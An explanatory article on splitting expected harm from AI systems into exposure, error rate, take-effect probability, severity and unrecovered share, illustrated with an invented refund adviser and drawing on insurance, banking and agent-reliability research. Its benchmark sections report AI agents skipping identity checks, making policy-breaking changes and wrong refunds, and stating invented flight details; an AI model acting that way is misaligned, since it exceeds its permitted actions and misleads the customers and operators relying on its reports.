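# Breaking expected AI harm into error rate, exposure, severity and reversibility

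## Expected harm and the formula that splits it

Expected harm is the average damage a system does over a stated period, with each possible outcome weighted by its probability. Insurers and banks have long estimated losses by breaking them into factors, such as how often something goes wrong and how much it costs when it does. Several researchers have recently applied this method to AI, particularly to AI agents, which make payments, delete files or send messages, whereas older systems only produced text for a person to read. Their formulas differ in detail, but most account for how often the system errs, how many consequential actions it takes, how bad each failure is and whether anyone can undo the damage.

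Tests of AI systems mostly measure only the error rate. Srivastava (2026) proposes a method for evaluating deployed AI systems in *R-BED*, and points out that evaluations usually report properties of a model, while people decide whether to deploy a whole configuration, including its tools, permissions and safeguards. A shopkeeper who learns that a model is right 98% of the time still does not know how much its mistakes will cost next month.

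The example throughout is an invented shop that handles 10,000 refund requests a month. An AI system reads each request and suggests an amount to a clerk, who approves or changes it. This is advisory use, because a person decides whether to carry out the system's output. The example later covers acting use, in which the system carries out the output itself.

### Averages, errors and harms

Suppose the system costs the shop nothing in nine months out of ten, and a botched update costs it $8,000 in the other. The expected harm is 0.9 × $0 + 0.1 × $8,000, or $800 a month, although no month costs $800. The expected value is a long-run average, so it does not predict the harm in any particular month. Nor does one bad month show how likely bad months are.

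In *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, Srivastava and Sah (2026) apply this kind of formula to Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after a faulty software deployment. They set the realised loss equal to the expected loss, put the chance that a failure leads to harm at 0.9 and the maximum exposure at $500 million, and solve for a failure probability of about 0.98 per deployment. This calculation treats one realised loss as if it were an average. If the deployment had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, the firm could still have lost $440 million that morning, and the calculation would still have given 0.98.

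An error here is an output or action that breaks a stated standard of correctness or permission, whether or not it harms anyone. If the system suggests a $300 refund for a $30 kettle, the error occurs as soon as the figure appears on the clerk's screen, even if the clerk spots it and nobody loses anything.

A system can also cause harm without making an error. Srivastava distinguishes failures from two other sources of harm: behaviour that meets every requirement, and misuse. The system may correctly follow the refund policy and turn away a customer whom the policy treats badly. A fraudster with a well-forged receipt may satisfy every written rule. The formula below counts only harm that begins with an error, so it leaves out both cases. Srivastava and Sah explicitly assume the same restriction in their proof. Where these other harms are possible, the total expected harm from the system is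 larger than the formula's result.

An error count means little without a total to compare it with. Two hundred wrong suggestions in a month would be terrible out of 1,000 but fairly good out of 100,000. Actuaries have a standard way to account for that total. The Casualty Actuarial Society's textbook (2001) defines claim frequency as *kC/E*, where *C* is the number of claims, *E* is the number of exposure units (such as one car insured for a year) and *k* is a scale factor. Setting *k* = 100 gives claims per hundred units.

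Srivastava asks for the same discipline with AI systems, and lists several populations that are easy to confuse. In the shop, they would be all the money that passes through refunds, the 10,000 decisions the system influences, the 200 or so affected by an error, and the much smaller number that lead to harm. A rate computed over one of these groups cannot be used as the rate for another.

### The working formula

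We can calculate the shop's monthly loss in five steps. The system makes 10,000 suggestions. Each is a consequential action, meaning an output that will change something outside the system if nobody stops it. Advice counts because the clerk may act on it. Two percent of the suggestions, or 200, are wrong. The clerk misses 10% of these errors, so 20 wrong refunds go out. Each does $200 of damage on average, for a total of $4,000. The shop later recovers 80% of this, mostly by asking customers to return the overpayment, leaving a loss of $800.

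In symbols:

**Expected harm = N × p × q × s × (1 − r)**

| Factor | What it measures | Unit | Refund adviser | Running result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure, N | consequential actions in the period | suggestions per month | 10,000 | 10,000 suggestions |
| Error rate, p | errors per consequential action | errors per suggestion | 0.02 | 200 errors |
| Take-effect probability, q | share of errors that get past every check | effective errors per error | 0.10 | 20 wrong refunds |
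| Severity, s | average damage before any repair | dollars per effective error | $200 | $4,000 |
| Unrecovered share, 1 − r | fraction of the damage that remains | none (dollars per dollar) | 0.20 | $800 |

The units cancel, leaving dollars per month. Dividing by N gives an expected harm of eight cents per suggestion.

Whether this is an approximation or an exact statement depends on how the shop measures the factors. Let *E* be the number of errors in the month's records, *T* the number of errors that took effect, *D* the damage they did and *U* the damage left after repairs. Then

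N × (E/N) × (T/E) × (D/T) × (U/D) = U.

Everything except *U* cancels. As long as each factor's denominator is the previous factor's numerator, the product equals the loss exactly, regardless of what the errors were like or how unevenly they were distributed. (If some stage is zero, the later ratios are undefined, but the loss is also zero.) A forecast uses expected totals instead of recorded ones, and the terms cancel in the same way. Because the formula is an identity, no experiment could refute it, and all the empirical information comes from the five measurements.

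Srivastava writes the identity in the language of probability, for one exposure at a time:

E[L | A] = P(F | A) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H, F, A].

The vertical bar means "given". *A* is the configured system, *F* the event that it fails, *H* the event that the failure causes harm after the safeguards have acted, *S* the severity of that harm and *L* the resulting loss. The three terms correspond to p, q and the damage per effective error. The working formula also multiplies by the number of actions and splits the damage into how much harm occurred and how much of it remained. Srivastava calls the equation a conditional identity, not a validated forecasting model. The earlier version by Srivastava and Sah also assumes that the failure probability does not depend on how automated the system is. They concede that this may not hold, for instance when automated systems take on more decisions and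 so run into more unusual cases. The later paper removes the assumption by conditioning every factor on *A*, but a change of configuration may then require new measurements of all of them.

Because q is the chance that the clerk approves a suggestion given that it is wrong, it must be measured only on wrong suggestions. Suppose the shop's manager uses the clerk's overall approval rate instead. If the clerk approves all 9,800 correct suggestions and 20 of the 200 wrong ones, that rate is 98.2%, and using it for q raises the estimate from $800 to $7,856. Severity, similarly, must be averaged only over the wrong suggestions that the clerk approves. A clerk who checks large refunds more carefully will let through mainly small mistakes, so the average size of all wrong suggestions would overstate the damage done by those that are approved.

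The recovered share, r, is the fraction of money recovered, not the fraction of incidents resolved. Suppose 19 of the 20 wrong refunds cost $100 each and the last one costs $2,100. If the shop gets back all 19 small refunds and none of the large one, it has resolved 95% of its incidents but recovered only $1,900 of $4,000, or 47.5%. Using 95% for r gives a remaining loss of $200, when the true loss is $2,100.

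Multiplying averages that different people measured on different cases can also give a wrong result when the factors rise and fall together. A later section covers this problem.

Expected harms also add up, and this requires few assumptions. If the expected loss is $500 a month on domestic orders and $300 on foreign ones, it is $800 on both, even if a single bug causes the errors in both groups on the same day. Srivastava states that, for any set of units or pathways, the expected total is the sum of the expected parts, provided that each expected loss is finite and no loss is counted twice. The losses don't have to be independent. The shop can therefore multiply eight cents by 10,000 without knowing whether errors come singly or in clusters, but it can't draw any conclusion about its worst month from the result.

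The working formula gives only the expected loss with the system in place, here $800 a month. Measuring the system's effect also requires an estimate of the loss without it, since clerks made mistakes before it was adopted. If refunds handled by clerks alone would have left $1,100 of lasting damage a month, the system has reduced the expected loss by $300. Srivastava calls this difference (−$300) incremental loss, notes that it can be negative, and asks for a stated baseline and a study design that supports the causal claim.

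### Insurance, credit and AI agents

The oldest related formula comes from insurance and multiplies two ratios. Claim frequency is the number of claims per exposure unit, and severity is the average loss per claim. Werner and Modlin (2016), in *Basic Ratemaking*, illustrate severity with 7,500 claims that produced $18,750,000 of reported losses, or $2,500 each. When the ratios are multiplied, the number of claims cancels, which leaves losses per exposure unit. Actuaries call this the pure premium, and the open textbook chapter *Premium Foundations* defines it directly as a ratio of claims to exposures. If those 7,500 claims had come from 100,000 insured cars, the frequency would be 7.5% and the pure premium $187.50 per car. An insurer that charged less than this, before expenses and investment income, would lose money on average.

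Banks use three factors. In the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005), which explains part of the international rules on bank capital, expected loss is

EL = PD × EAD × LGD.

PD, the probability of default, is the average percentage of borrowers in a rating grade who default within a year. EAD, exposure at default, is the amount they owe when they default, including credit they have not yet drawn but probably will by then. LGD, loss given default, is the percentage of that amount that the bank does not get back after, for example, selling the collateral. The factor 1 − r comes from LGD.

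According to the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, banks treat expected loss as a cost of doing business and cover it through the price of credit and through provisions. They hold capital for the larger losses that come now and then, and the rules derive the amount from the far end of the loss distribution. So banking, the field that gave AI researchers their template, already uses expected loss only to set a budget and relies on a different calculation to prepare for a bad year.

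Two economists in the US Federal Reserve system have translated the bank formula for AI agents. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, a preliminary paper that speaks only for its authors, write expected harm as

EH ≈ PHA × SGH × BR.

The probability of harmful action (PHA) replaces the probability of default. Severity given harm (SGH) replaces loss given default and equals the magnitude of the harm times 1 − ψ. The recoverability, ψ, is the chance of detecting the harm in time multiplied by the chance of repairing it once detected. Blast radius (BR), the records, accounts, systems or dollars that an action can reach, replaces exposure at default. As with undrawn credit, the relevant reach is the reach under stress, because an attacker may activate permissions that the agent holds but never uses.

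Actuaries use "exposure" to mean a number of insured units, banks use it to mean a sum of money, and Nagaraj and Lee apply it to the reach of an action. In the working formula, exposure is always the number of consequential actions, and blast radius is a component of severity. The treatment of detection also differs. A clerk who stops a wrong refund before it is sent lowers q, while one who finds it a week later and recovers the money raises r, and only the later catch belongs in ψ.

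Nagaraj and Lee compute their first factor over an episode, one bounded interaction with up to *T* consequential steps. With a chance *h* of a harmful action at each step,

PHA = 1 − (1 − h)^T.

This is the probability of at least one harmful action. Under the formula, doubling *T* less than doubles this probability, although they say the increase is more than proportional when *h* is small. With *h* at 1%, ten steps give 9.6% and twenty steps give 18.2%. The shortfall grows with the length of the episode, since a probability cannot pass 100%. For the refund adviser, *h* is 0.02 × 0.10, or 0.002 per suggestion. Over a month of 10,000 suggestions, at least one wrong refund is practically certain, so PHA is practically 1, while the expected number of wrong refunds is 20. The three-factor version suits short sessions in which a second harmful action is unlikely. A month's traffic requires counting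 actions, which is why the working formula has an N.

They use an approximation sign because an attack may raise all three factors at once. They also warn that their numerical parameters are illustrative, and that nobody has yet worked out how to estimate such quantities from records of real deployments. They offer a structure, and they acknowledge that the analogy with banking is limited. A bank can hold capital against loan losses because both are sums of money. Leaked records, erroneous payments and regulatory breaches have no common unit, and no later payment can reverse some of them.

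### Kaplan and Garrick on "probability times consequence"

All these formulas produce a single number. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981), one of the best-known papers in risk analysis, objects to this. It calls the common saying that risk is probability times consequence misleading, and prefers "probability *and* consequence".

Their definition starts from three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each answer is a triplet (*s*, *p*, *x*), where *s* is a scenario, *p* its probability and *x* its damage. (These letters differ from the ones above.) The risk is the whole set of triplets. To show it on a graph, they sort the scenarios by damage and plot, for each level of damage, the probability of suffering at least that much. They call the resulting falling line the risk curve.

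Kaplan and Garrick raise two objections to the product. With a single scenario, it can give a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance the same score, though the two are plainly different. With many scenarios, the products add up to the mean of the risk curve, whereas Kaplan and Garrick define risk as the curve itself. They also find a single curve insufficient, because nobody knows the frequencies exactly. For example, the shop's figure of 10% for errors that get past the clerk may come from a trial in which the clerk missed 5 of 50 planted errors, and a true rate of 5% or 20% would also fit that result fairly well. Each plausible rate gives its own curve, so the full statement of the risk is a family of curves with a degree of confidence attached to each.

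They also add a residual scenario to the list, for everything the analyst has not thought of. Its probability is not zero, and they propose to estimate it with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of evidence. Here the evidence is that no unforeseen event has happened so far. The working formula has no term for such events. If the shop's error rate comes from a test set, it covers only the kinds of error in that set.

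In *The Words of Risk Analysis*, a published talk, Kaplan (1997) repeated that risk defined this way is not a number, a curve or a vector, because none of these is big enough in general. More recently, *Quantitative Risk Analysis* (Paté-Cornell, 2025) cites the 1981 paper and also emphasizes the whole range of outcomes, describing risk by their probability distribution.

The mean is still correct, and Kaplan and Garrick allow that an analyst can reduce the curves to one number by taking an expectation, and that numbers are easy to rank. They object to how much information this destroys. Consider two versions of the refund adviser, both with an expected harm of $800 a month. In the first, errors are unrelated to one another and about 20 wrong refunds go out every month. If each leaves about the same loss, the monthly total stays fairly close to $800. In the second, the system makes no errors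 in nine months out of ten, but in the remaining month a botched update makes one suggestion in five wrong. That month brings 2,000 errors, 200 wrong refunds and $40,000 of damage, of which $8,000 is never recovered. A shop that can absorb a loss of $2,000 in any one month could run the first version for years, but the second would ruin it in the first bad month. If bad months occur at random, the first one comes in the tenth month on average.

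## Error rate: what counts as an error, and out of how many

The shop's error rate of 2% depends on what the shop counts as an error and what it divides the number of errors by, and it has to decide both before measuring. These choices differ between tests of AI systems.

Suppose the shop tries the refund adviser on 200 old requests. For each one, the system should look up the purchase date, suggest an amount and file a reason code, an internal label that nobody acts on. It files the wrong code in 40 cases and suggests the wrong amount in 4 others. In another 20, it suggests the right amount but skips the date lookup that the rules require. Someone who compares the finished records with an answer key will find 44 failed tasks, or 22%. An auditor who looks for skipped checks will find a broken rule in 20 cases, or 10%. The clerk sees a wrong amount in 4 of the 200 suggestions, or 2%, and the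 working formula uses this rate of wrong consequential actions. Fixing the reason codes would cut task failures from 22% to 2% but save the shop no money.

The shop could also count the 20 skipped checks as errors, since each of those suggestions broke a rule. The error rate would then be 12%, or 1,200 errors a month. The clerk approves all 1,000 errors in which only the check was skipped, because the amounts look right, along with the usual 20 wrong refunds, so q rises to 85%. Average severity falls to $3.92, because nearly all the errors that take effect do no damage. The product is still $4,000 before repairs. Either definition works if the shop uses it for every factor. If one person supplies the 12% and another supplies a q of 10% and a severity of $200, both measured on wrong amounts only, the estimated monthly loss after repairs is $4,800 instead of the true $800.

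### Successful tasks that break rules

AI agents often break a rule while completing a task. Cao, Driouich and Thomas studied this in *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) using τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves a simulated customer of an airline or an online shop. The agent has a written policy to follow and tools for reading and changing the company's database. It normally passes if the database ends in the right state, so an agent that skips an identity check and then changes the right booking still passes.

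They ran three models four times on each task and had GPT-5 judge the transcripts. They then recounted the successes, keeping only those in which the agent followed the policy, described it correctly, reported data accurately, did what it claimed to have done, respected the customer's wishes and answered every question.

| Model | Retail: all successes | Retail: without violations | Airline: all successes | Airline: without violations |
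|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of the successes involved at least one violation, depending on the model and domain. In retail, Mistral scores higher than Kimi on the ordinary count but lower on the stricter one. Cao and colleagues checked all 131 airline successes that the judge had flagged and confirmed about 94% to 95% of the flags for each model. The judge therefore raised few false alarms, but this check doesn't measure how many violations it missed.

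None of these percentages is a value of p, because the recount treats all violations alike, and many concern what the agent said. Of Mistral's airline violations, 28% were misreported data, such as invented flight details, and 24% were actions that broke policy. A false statement belongs in p only if someone may act on it. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes an Air Canada customer who asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot wrongly told him that he could claim the discount after travelling, so he bought a full-price ticket. The airline refused the refund, and a tribunal ordered it to pay damages. The chatbot's statement was a consequential action, even though the chatbot changed no database.

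### The Princeton reliability study

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. The first, GAIA, has 165 questions that require web searches, code or reading files, and an answer counts as correct only if it matches a short reference answer. The second was the airline part of τ-bench. They used only 26 of its 50 tasks because an earlier audit had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in the other 24.

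Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers also reworded the instructions, injected faults into tool calls with a probability of 20%, changed the data format and asked the agents how confident they were. They used the results to score the agents on consistency, robustness and predictability, and averaged the three scores to get overall reliability.

One run per task is not enough to measure how consistent an agent's results are. If an agent succeeds on a share *a* of its attempts at a task, its outcome consistency on that task is (2*a* − 1)². Five successes or five failures out of five give 1, and three successes give 0.04. An agent with a 40% failure rate might fail the same 40% of tasks every time, or fail every task on two attempts out of five. The shop would expect the same number of errors either way, but if the failures always fell on the same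 kinds of request, it could send those requests straight to the clerk.

Accuracy rose steadily over these two years of releases, but reliability rose much less. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely on GAIA.

Rule-breaking improved more clearly. To measure it, the researchers gave GPT-4o the full record of each run and a list of constraints. The airline constraints covered unauthorized changes, wrong charges and refunds, skipped identity checks and giving in to pressure to bend the policy. For each constraint, GPT-4o had to decide whether the agent had broken it and quote the evidence. A separate prompt asked it to grade errors from 0 to 10 for severity. The researchers converted grades from 1.5 to 5.5 into a weight of 0.25, grades up to 8 into 0.5 and higher grades into 1, and gave each task the weight of its worst violation. They then calculated

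risk = P(violation) × E[severity | violation],

and subtracted this from 1 to get a safety score. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark*, the page of the project's public dashboard that covers the 26 airline tasks, includes an agent that broke a constraint in 33% of tasks, with a mean severity of 0.58. Its risk is 0.33 × 0.58, or 0.19, and its safety score is 0.81.

Rabanser and colleagues call this decomposition a mathematical identity and not a design choice. That is true of the multiplication, for the same reason that the working formula is exact, but they did choose the weights. (Severity scales have their own section below.)

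Some violations do no damage. For example, an airline agent might change a booking for its real owner but skip the identity check because the caller volunteered a booking reference. A stranger who guessed a reference could change a booking the same way, and an airline that counted only losses wouldn't learn about the weakness until someone exploited it.

The most recent frontier models had much lower violation rates, and severe violations were rare. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common kind of violation in every model. A March 2026 version of the Princeton HAL dashboard lists 13 agents with violation rates between 1% and 33% on the airline tasks, and the more accurate agents generally had lower rates.

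On GAIA, accuracy and compliance were almost unrelated. Princeton HAL's *Safety on GAIA* lists an agent that answered only 20% of the questions correctly but had a compliance score of 1.00, after rounding. This is surely partly because looking up facts gives an agent few chances to break a rule. But one of the GAIA constraints in the study's appendix forbids stating false information as fact, and an agent with such low accuracy would seem bound to do that fairly often. GPT-4o probably interpreted this constraint narrowly.

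Princeton HAL's *Agent*, a dashboard page on the newer model GPT-5.5, lists accuracies of 62.8% and 79.5% on the two benchmarks, with safety scores of 1.00 and 0.96. A safety score of 0.96 means a risk of 0.04. With the study's weights, that risk could come from low-severity violations in 16% of tasks or highest-severity violations in 4%. Finding p therefore requires the violation rate itself.

Even the violation rate can differ from p, because it is a share of tasks, whereas p is a share of the consequential actions in which the error could have occurred. Suppose an agent pays a wrong refund in 5 of 130 runs. That is 3.8% of runs, but if only 40 runs involved a refund, the agent got 12.5% of its refunds wrong. The higher figure is the relevant one for a shop where every request concerns a refund. The section on exposure covers how errors accumulate over a task with many steps.

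The sample is also small. Running 26 tasks five times each gives 130 runs, so a violation rate of 1% corresponds to about one run, and an agent with that rate has a severity score based on a single case. The researchers acknowledge that an automated judge brings reliability problems, and they list human validation as future work. I would trust the downward trend more than the levels, because the same judge graded every model.

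Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall reliability score because, they argue, violations are tail events. Averaging would hide the risk from an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1%. Even with the top severity weight, such an agent would have a safety score of 0.99. If it scored 0.80 on each of the other three dimensions, including safety would raise its average to about 0.85. They therefore treat safety as a hard constraint that rules out any deterioration.

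This argument also applies to the safety score, which is an average and is 0.99 for that agent. They cite Kaplan and Garrick for the product of probability and severity, but Kaplan and Garrick had objected to reducing risk to that product.

### How little a clean test proves

Suppose an improved version of the adviser gets through a test without one wrong amount. If its true error rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

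upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

Srivastava calculates that it takes 29 trials without an error to bound the error rate below 10%, 299 to bound it below 1%, and 2,995 to bound it below 0.1%. The bound is roughly three divided by the number of trials, so a bound ten times lower takes ten times as many trials. A system that passes 299 trials without an error could still make almost 100 wrong suggestions out of 10,000 a month. A single error in 299 trials would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

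The 95% means that a system with a true error rate of 1% would fail at least one of the 299 trials about 19 times in 20. The chance that this particular system's error rate is below 1% isn't necessarily 95%, because it also depends on what the shop had reason to believe before the test.

Srivastava asks evaluators to fix the highest tolerable error rate before testing, and to treat the question as unresolved if the upper bound exceeds that rate. Without a rule like this, a team can keep running tests until one comes out clean. A system that errs 10% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting through a given batch of 29 trials without error, but a 38% chance of doing so in at least one of ten batches.

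The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. Repeated attempts at the same task are not, because an agent that can do a task once is likely to be able to do it again. If all 130 airline runs were independent and free of violations, the upper bound on the violation rate would be 2.3%. If the five attempts at each task always had the same result, there would be only 26 independent trials, and the bound would be 10.9%. The correct bound is presumably between these two figures.

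A measured error rate also includes only the failures that the grader notices. If the person or model grading the test misses a third of all failures, 299 trials with no detected failures bound the true error rate below about 1.5%, not 1%.

The hardest assumption to meet is that the test cases come from the same distribution as the cases in real use. The error rate depends on the mix of cases as well as on the system. Suppose the adviser errs on 1% of ordinary requests and 11% of requests with gift receipts. If a tenth of requests involve gift receipts, its error rate is 2%. If that share rises to 40% in December, the error rate rises to 5%, even though the system hasn't changed.

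The shop can at least count its gift receipts, but counting is harder for AI agents in general. Rabanser and colleagues argue that agents currently lack a clear definition of failure, a known distribution of demands and specified operating conditions, all of which classical reliability engineering presupposes. An agent may meet web pages, tools and instructions that nobody listed in advance, and the software and users around it keep changing. In their experiments, several models did noticeably worse on GAIA when the questions were reworded in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations but the same meaning. A shop that tests on tidy archived requests could easily miss such a drop in performance.

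### Harm without error

The working formula leaves out harm from behaviour that meets every requirement and harm from misuse. Srivastava gives each its own term.

For intended behaviour, the term is

E[L_N | A] = P(N | A) × E[S | N, A],

where *N* is the event that the configured system *A* causes harm while doing exactly what its specification requires, and *S* is the severity. The equation has no failure probability. Suppose the shop's policy refuses refunds more than 30 days after purchase, and the adviser applies it faithfully. Every month, 50 customers whose parcels arrived late miss the deadline through no fault of their own and lose $40 each. That is 10,000 × 0.005 × $40, or $2,000 a month. It is more than twice the $800 that remains from errors, and cutting the error rate to zero wouldn't reduce it at all. To find this harm, the shop has to look at what happens to customers after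 correct decisions, which an accuracy test never does.

What counts as an error depends on the shop's written policy. If the shop changed its policy to count the 30 days from delivery, and the adviser kept counting from purchase, the same 50 refusals would become errors. The measured error rate would rise by half a percentage point, though customers would be no worse off. A company can also lower its error rate by loosening its rules. Cao and colleagues acknowledge a related limit of their method, which can check an agent against explicit policies but not unwritten professional norms.

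Misuse requires a chain of three factors:

E[L_M | A] = P(attempt) × P(success | attempt, controls) × E[S | success].

Suppose 1% of refund requests come with a forged receipt, 20% of these succeed, and each success costs the shop $150 that it never recovers. With 10,000 requests a month, the expected monthly loss is 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.20 × $150 = $3,000.

The attempt rate is harder to estimate than an ordinary error rate because fraudsters respond to the system. If they learn that forged receipts work and attempts triple, the loss rises to $9,000, even though the adviser and its success rate against fraud haven't changed. Srivastava therefore limits any result to the attacker effort and system version that the evaluators tested. The Princeton study excludes deliberate attacks, so even its best safety scores aren't evidence about this term.

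The three terms add up to $5,800 a month in losses to the shop and its customers, provided that no loss is counted twice. Some might be. For example, if a fraudster exploits the fact that the adviser often skips the date check, the shop could record the loss under both error and misuse. When the overlap between categories is unknown, Srivastava puts the total between the largest single term and the sum, which here means between $3,000 and $5,800.

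## Exposure: how many consequential actions a system takes

If the refund adviser's error rate stays at 2% while the shop's monthly requests rise from 10,000 to 20,000, its monthly errors rise from 200 to 400. The expected harm also doubles if the other factors stay the same, even though an accuracy test would give the same result before and after the increase.

Exposure counts consequential actions, not the money at stake. Suppose the shop's 10,000 monthly refunds average $50 each, while a furniture dealer pays 100 refunds a month averaging $5,000. Both pay out $500,000 a month, but at an error rate of 2% the shop should expect 200 errors and the dealer two. Refund size, like blast radius, belongs in severity, and including it in N as well would count it twice. Srivastava warns against treating nominal exposure, the full value that passes through a process, as an estimate of loss. For the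 refund adviser, the nominal exposure is $500,000 a month and the expected loss is $800.

The shop also needs a rule for what counts as one action. If the system pays a refund, emails the customer and corrects the stock record for each request, 10,000 requests produce 30,000 consequential actions. Looking up the purchase date doesn't count towards N, because it changes nothing outside the system. A misread date does damage only through the payment that follows. A single command can also affect many customers, for example by refunding all 500 buyers of a recalled kettle. The shop can treat this as one action with 500 times the usual severity, or as 500 actions that go right or wrong together. The expected loss is the same either way, as long as the shop counts errors and damage by the same rule.

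### Choosing the denominator

Suppose the shop sells 100,000 orders a month and customers ask for refunds on 10,000 of them. The adviser influences all 10,000 decisions, makes an error in 200, and 20 of those errors end in a wrong refund. The shop can report these 20 cases as a share of three different totals.

| Denominator | Number per month | Wrong refunds as a share |
|---|---|---|
| All orders | 100,000 | 0.02% |
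| Decisions the adviser influenced | 10,000 | 0.2% |
| Decisions touched by an error | 200 | 10% |

All three rates are correct. A supplier selling the adviser would probably quote 0.02%, and a critic would quote 10%. To forecast next month's wrong refunds, the shop should multiply 0.2% by the number of suggestions it expects. The 0.02% rate works only if the share of orders that lead to refund requests stays the same, and the 10% rate helps only if the shop already knows how many errors there will be.

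It can be hard to tell which decisions the adviser influenced. If the clerk settles 4,000 requests before looking at the suggestion, the adviser influenced only 6,000, and the rate of wrong refunds among those is 0.33%. If the clerk later starts relying on the adviser for every request, the shop should expect about 33 wrong refunds a month instead of 20. A manager who divided by 10,000 in both cases would see the rate rise from 0.2% to 0.33% and think that the adviser had got worse.

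Calculating an error rate requires a count of all the actions taken, which sometimes nobody has recorded. In *Action Must Be Taken to Further Reduce the Current Accident Rate*, Weener (1992) reports that in 67 accidents where pilots abandoned a takeoff at high speed, about two-thirds of the decisions to stop or continue were wrong. He adds that much less is known about the cases that ended well. Pilots who chose correctly mostly had no accident and so never entered the sample, which means that two-thirds is not the rate at which pilots choose wrongly. Similarly, a list of AI incidents can't give an error rate unless someone also counts the actions that caused no trouble.

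Weener's figures also show why the unit of exposure matters. Two-thirds of the accidents that destroyed a jet happened during takeoff, initial climb, final approach or landing, which take up about 6 minutes of a typical 100-minute flight. Per minute, these phases were about 30 times as dangerous as the rest of the flight. If airlines replaced short flights with long ones, flying hours would rise much faster than accidents, and the accident rate per hour would fall even though no flight had become safer. For the same reason, hours of operation would be a poor measure of exposure for an AI agent that spends most of its time reading and occasionally makes a payment.

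### The chance of at least one error

An agent may take many steps to finish one job, and a single error can spoil it. If *h* is the chance of an error at each step, multiplying the chances that each step goes right gives (1 − *h*)^*T* as the chance that all *T* steps do. The chance of at least one error is therefore 1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*, the episode formula from the first section.

The expected number of errors is simply *T* × *h*. With *h* at 1%, the two quantities grow as follows.

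| Steps | Chance of at least one error | Expected number of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.1 |
| 20 | 18.2% | 0.2 |
| 100 | 63.4% | 1 |
| 200 | 86.6% | 2 |

Doubling the number of steps doubles the expected number of errors but less than doubles the chance of at least one error. If that chance is *P* for *T* steps, it is 1 − (1 − *P*)² for 2*T* steps, which equals 2*P* − *P*². The *P*² is the chance that both halves of the job contain an error, and it is subtracted because such a job has at least two errors but counts as only one job with an error.

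If *h*, the chance of an error at each step, is small and constant, the chance of at least one error grows almost in proportion to the number of steps, but never faster. Doubling the number of steps could more than double that chance if later steps were riskier, perhaps because an agent loses track of its instructions during a long job. If *h* were 1% for the first ten steps and 1.5% for the next ten, the chance of at least one error would rise from 9.6% after ten steps to 22.2% after twenty.

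The quantity the shop needs depends on what an error does. If any mistake could wipe the only copy of the order records, the shop should estimate the probability that a job contains at least one mistake. It should estimate the expected number of mistakes when each one is a wrong refund that costs money separately.

Long jobs require very low error rates. For a 95% chance of completing 200 steps without an error, *h* has to be about 0.026%, or one error in 3,900 steps. By the rule for clean tests in the previous section, establishing that rate with 95% confidence would take nearly 11,700 independent trials without an error.

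### Shared causes, knock-on errors and self-correction

The multiplication works only if the chance of an error at each step, given no earlier errors, stays at *h*. Many real jobs do not meet this condition because errors at different steps share a cause.

Suppose an agent misreads the refund policy at the start of one job in 100, gets all 100 steps of that job wrong, and makes no errors in the other 99 jobs. Each step still has a 1% chance of going wrong, and the average is still one error per job. But the chance that a job contains an error is 1%, rather than the 63.4% it would be if errors were independent. Someone who watched 50 of these jobs would have a 60% chance of seeing no errors, even though each failed job would give the shop 100 of them.

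Less extreme cases fall in between. If half of the jobs never go wrong and the other half carry a 2% risk of error at each step, the average risk per step is again 1%, and the chance of at least one error in a 100-step job is 43.4%. Applying the average rate to every job would therefore overstate how many jobs contain an error and understate how many errors those jobs contain.

Errors can also cause further errors. If an agent opens the wrong customer's account, everything it does there will be wrong. This doesn't change the chance of at least one error, which depends only on the risk of a first error at each step, but it raises the expected number of errors. In a ten-step job with a 1% risk of a first error at each step, the expected number is about 0.53 if the first error makes every later step wrong, compared with 0.1 if errors are independent. An error rate measured on single steps, each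 starting from a correct state, would not include these later errors.

An agent does less damage if it catches its own mistakes. If it catches 60% of its errors before they take effect, the rate of uncaught errors falls from 1% to 0.4% per step, and the chance of at least one uncaught error in 100 steps falls from 63.4% to 33.0%. This calculation assumes that the agent catches each error independently. An agent that has misread a refund policy will probably check its work against the same misreading and miss the resulting errors. Corrections are also actions, so they add steps at which something else can go wrong.

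### Two cases of rising volume

In the early 1990s, Boeing warned airlines that growing traffic could lead to more accidents each year even if the accident rate fell. Weener found that the rate of hull losses, accidents that destroy the aircraft, had stayed at about 1.5 per million flights for 15 years. He expected the rate to keep declining gradually, but with many more flights, he concluded that there could be five more accidents a year by 2005. Time's *Our Regularly Scheduled Crash* reported a gloomier Boeing forecast of 20 to 25 fatal hull losses a year by 2005, compared with an average of about 13 in the 1980s.

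The best-known version of the warning is in the White House Commission on Aviation Safety and Security's *Final Report* (1997), which cited a Boeing projection that by 2015 an airliner would crash somewhere in the world almost weekly unless the global accident rate fell. At Weener's rate, 52 hull losses a year would correspond to about 35 million flights. The US fatal accident rate was already very low, at 0.3 per million departures, but it had hardly changed in two decades. The commission recommended cutting it by a factor of five within ten years.

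GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2000), a report by the audit agency of the US Congress, made a similar calculation for American commercial flights, which had an average of 6 fatal accidents a year from 1994 to 1996. If the accident rate stayed the same, the expected growth in flight hours would raise that number to about 9 a year by 2007.

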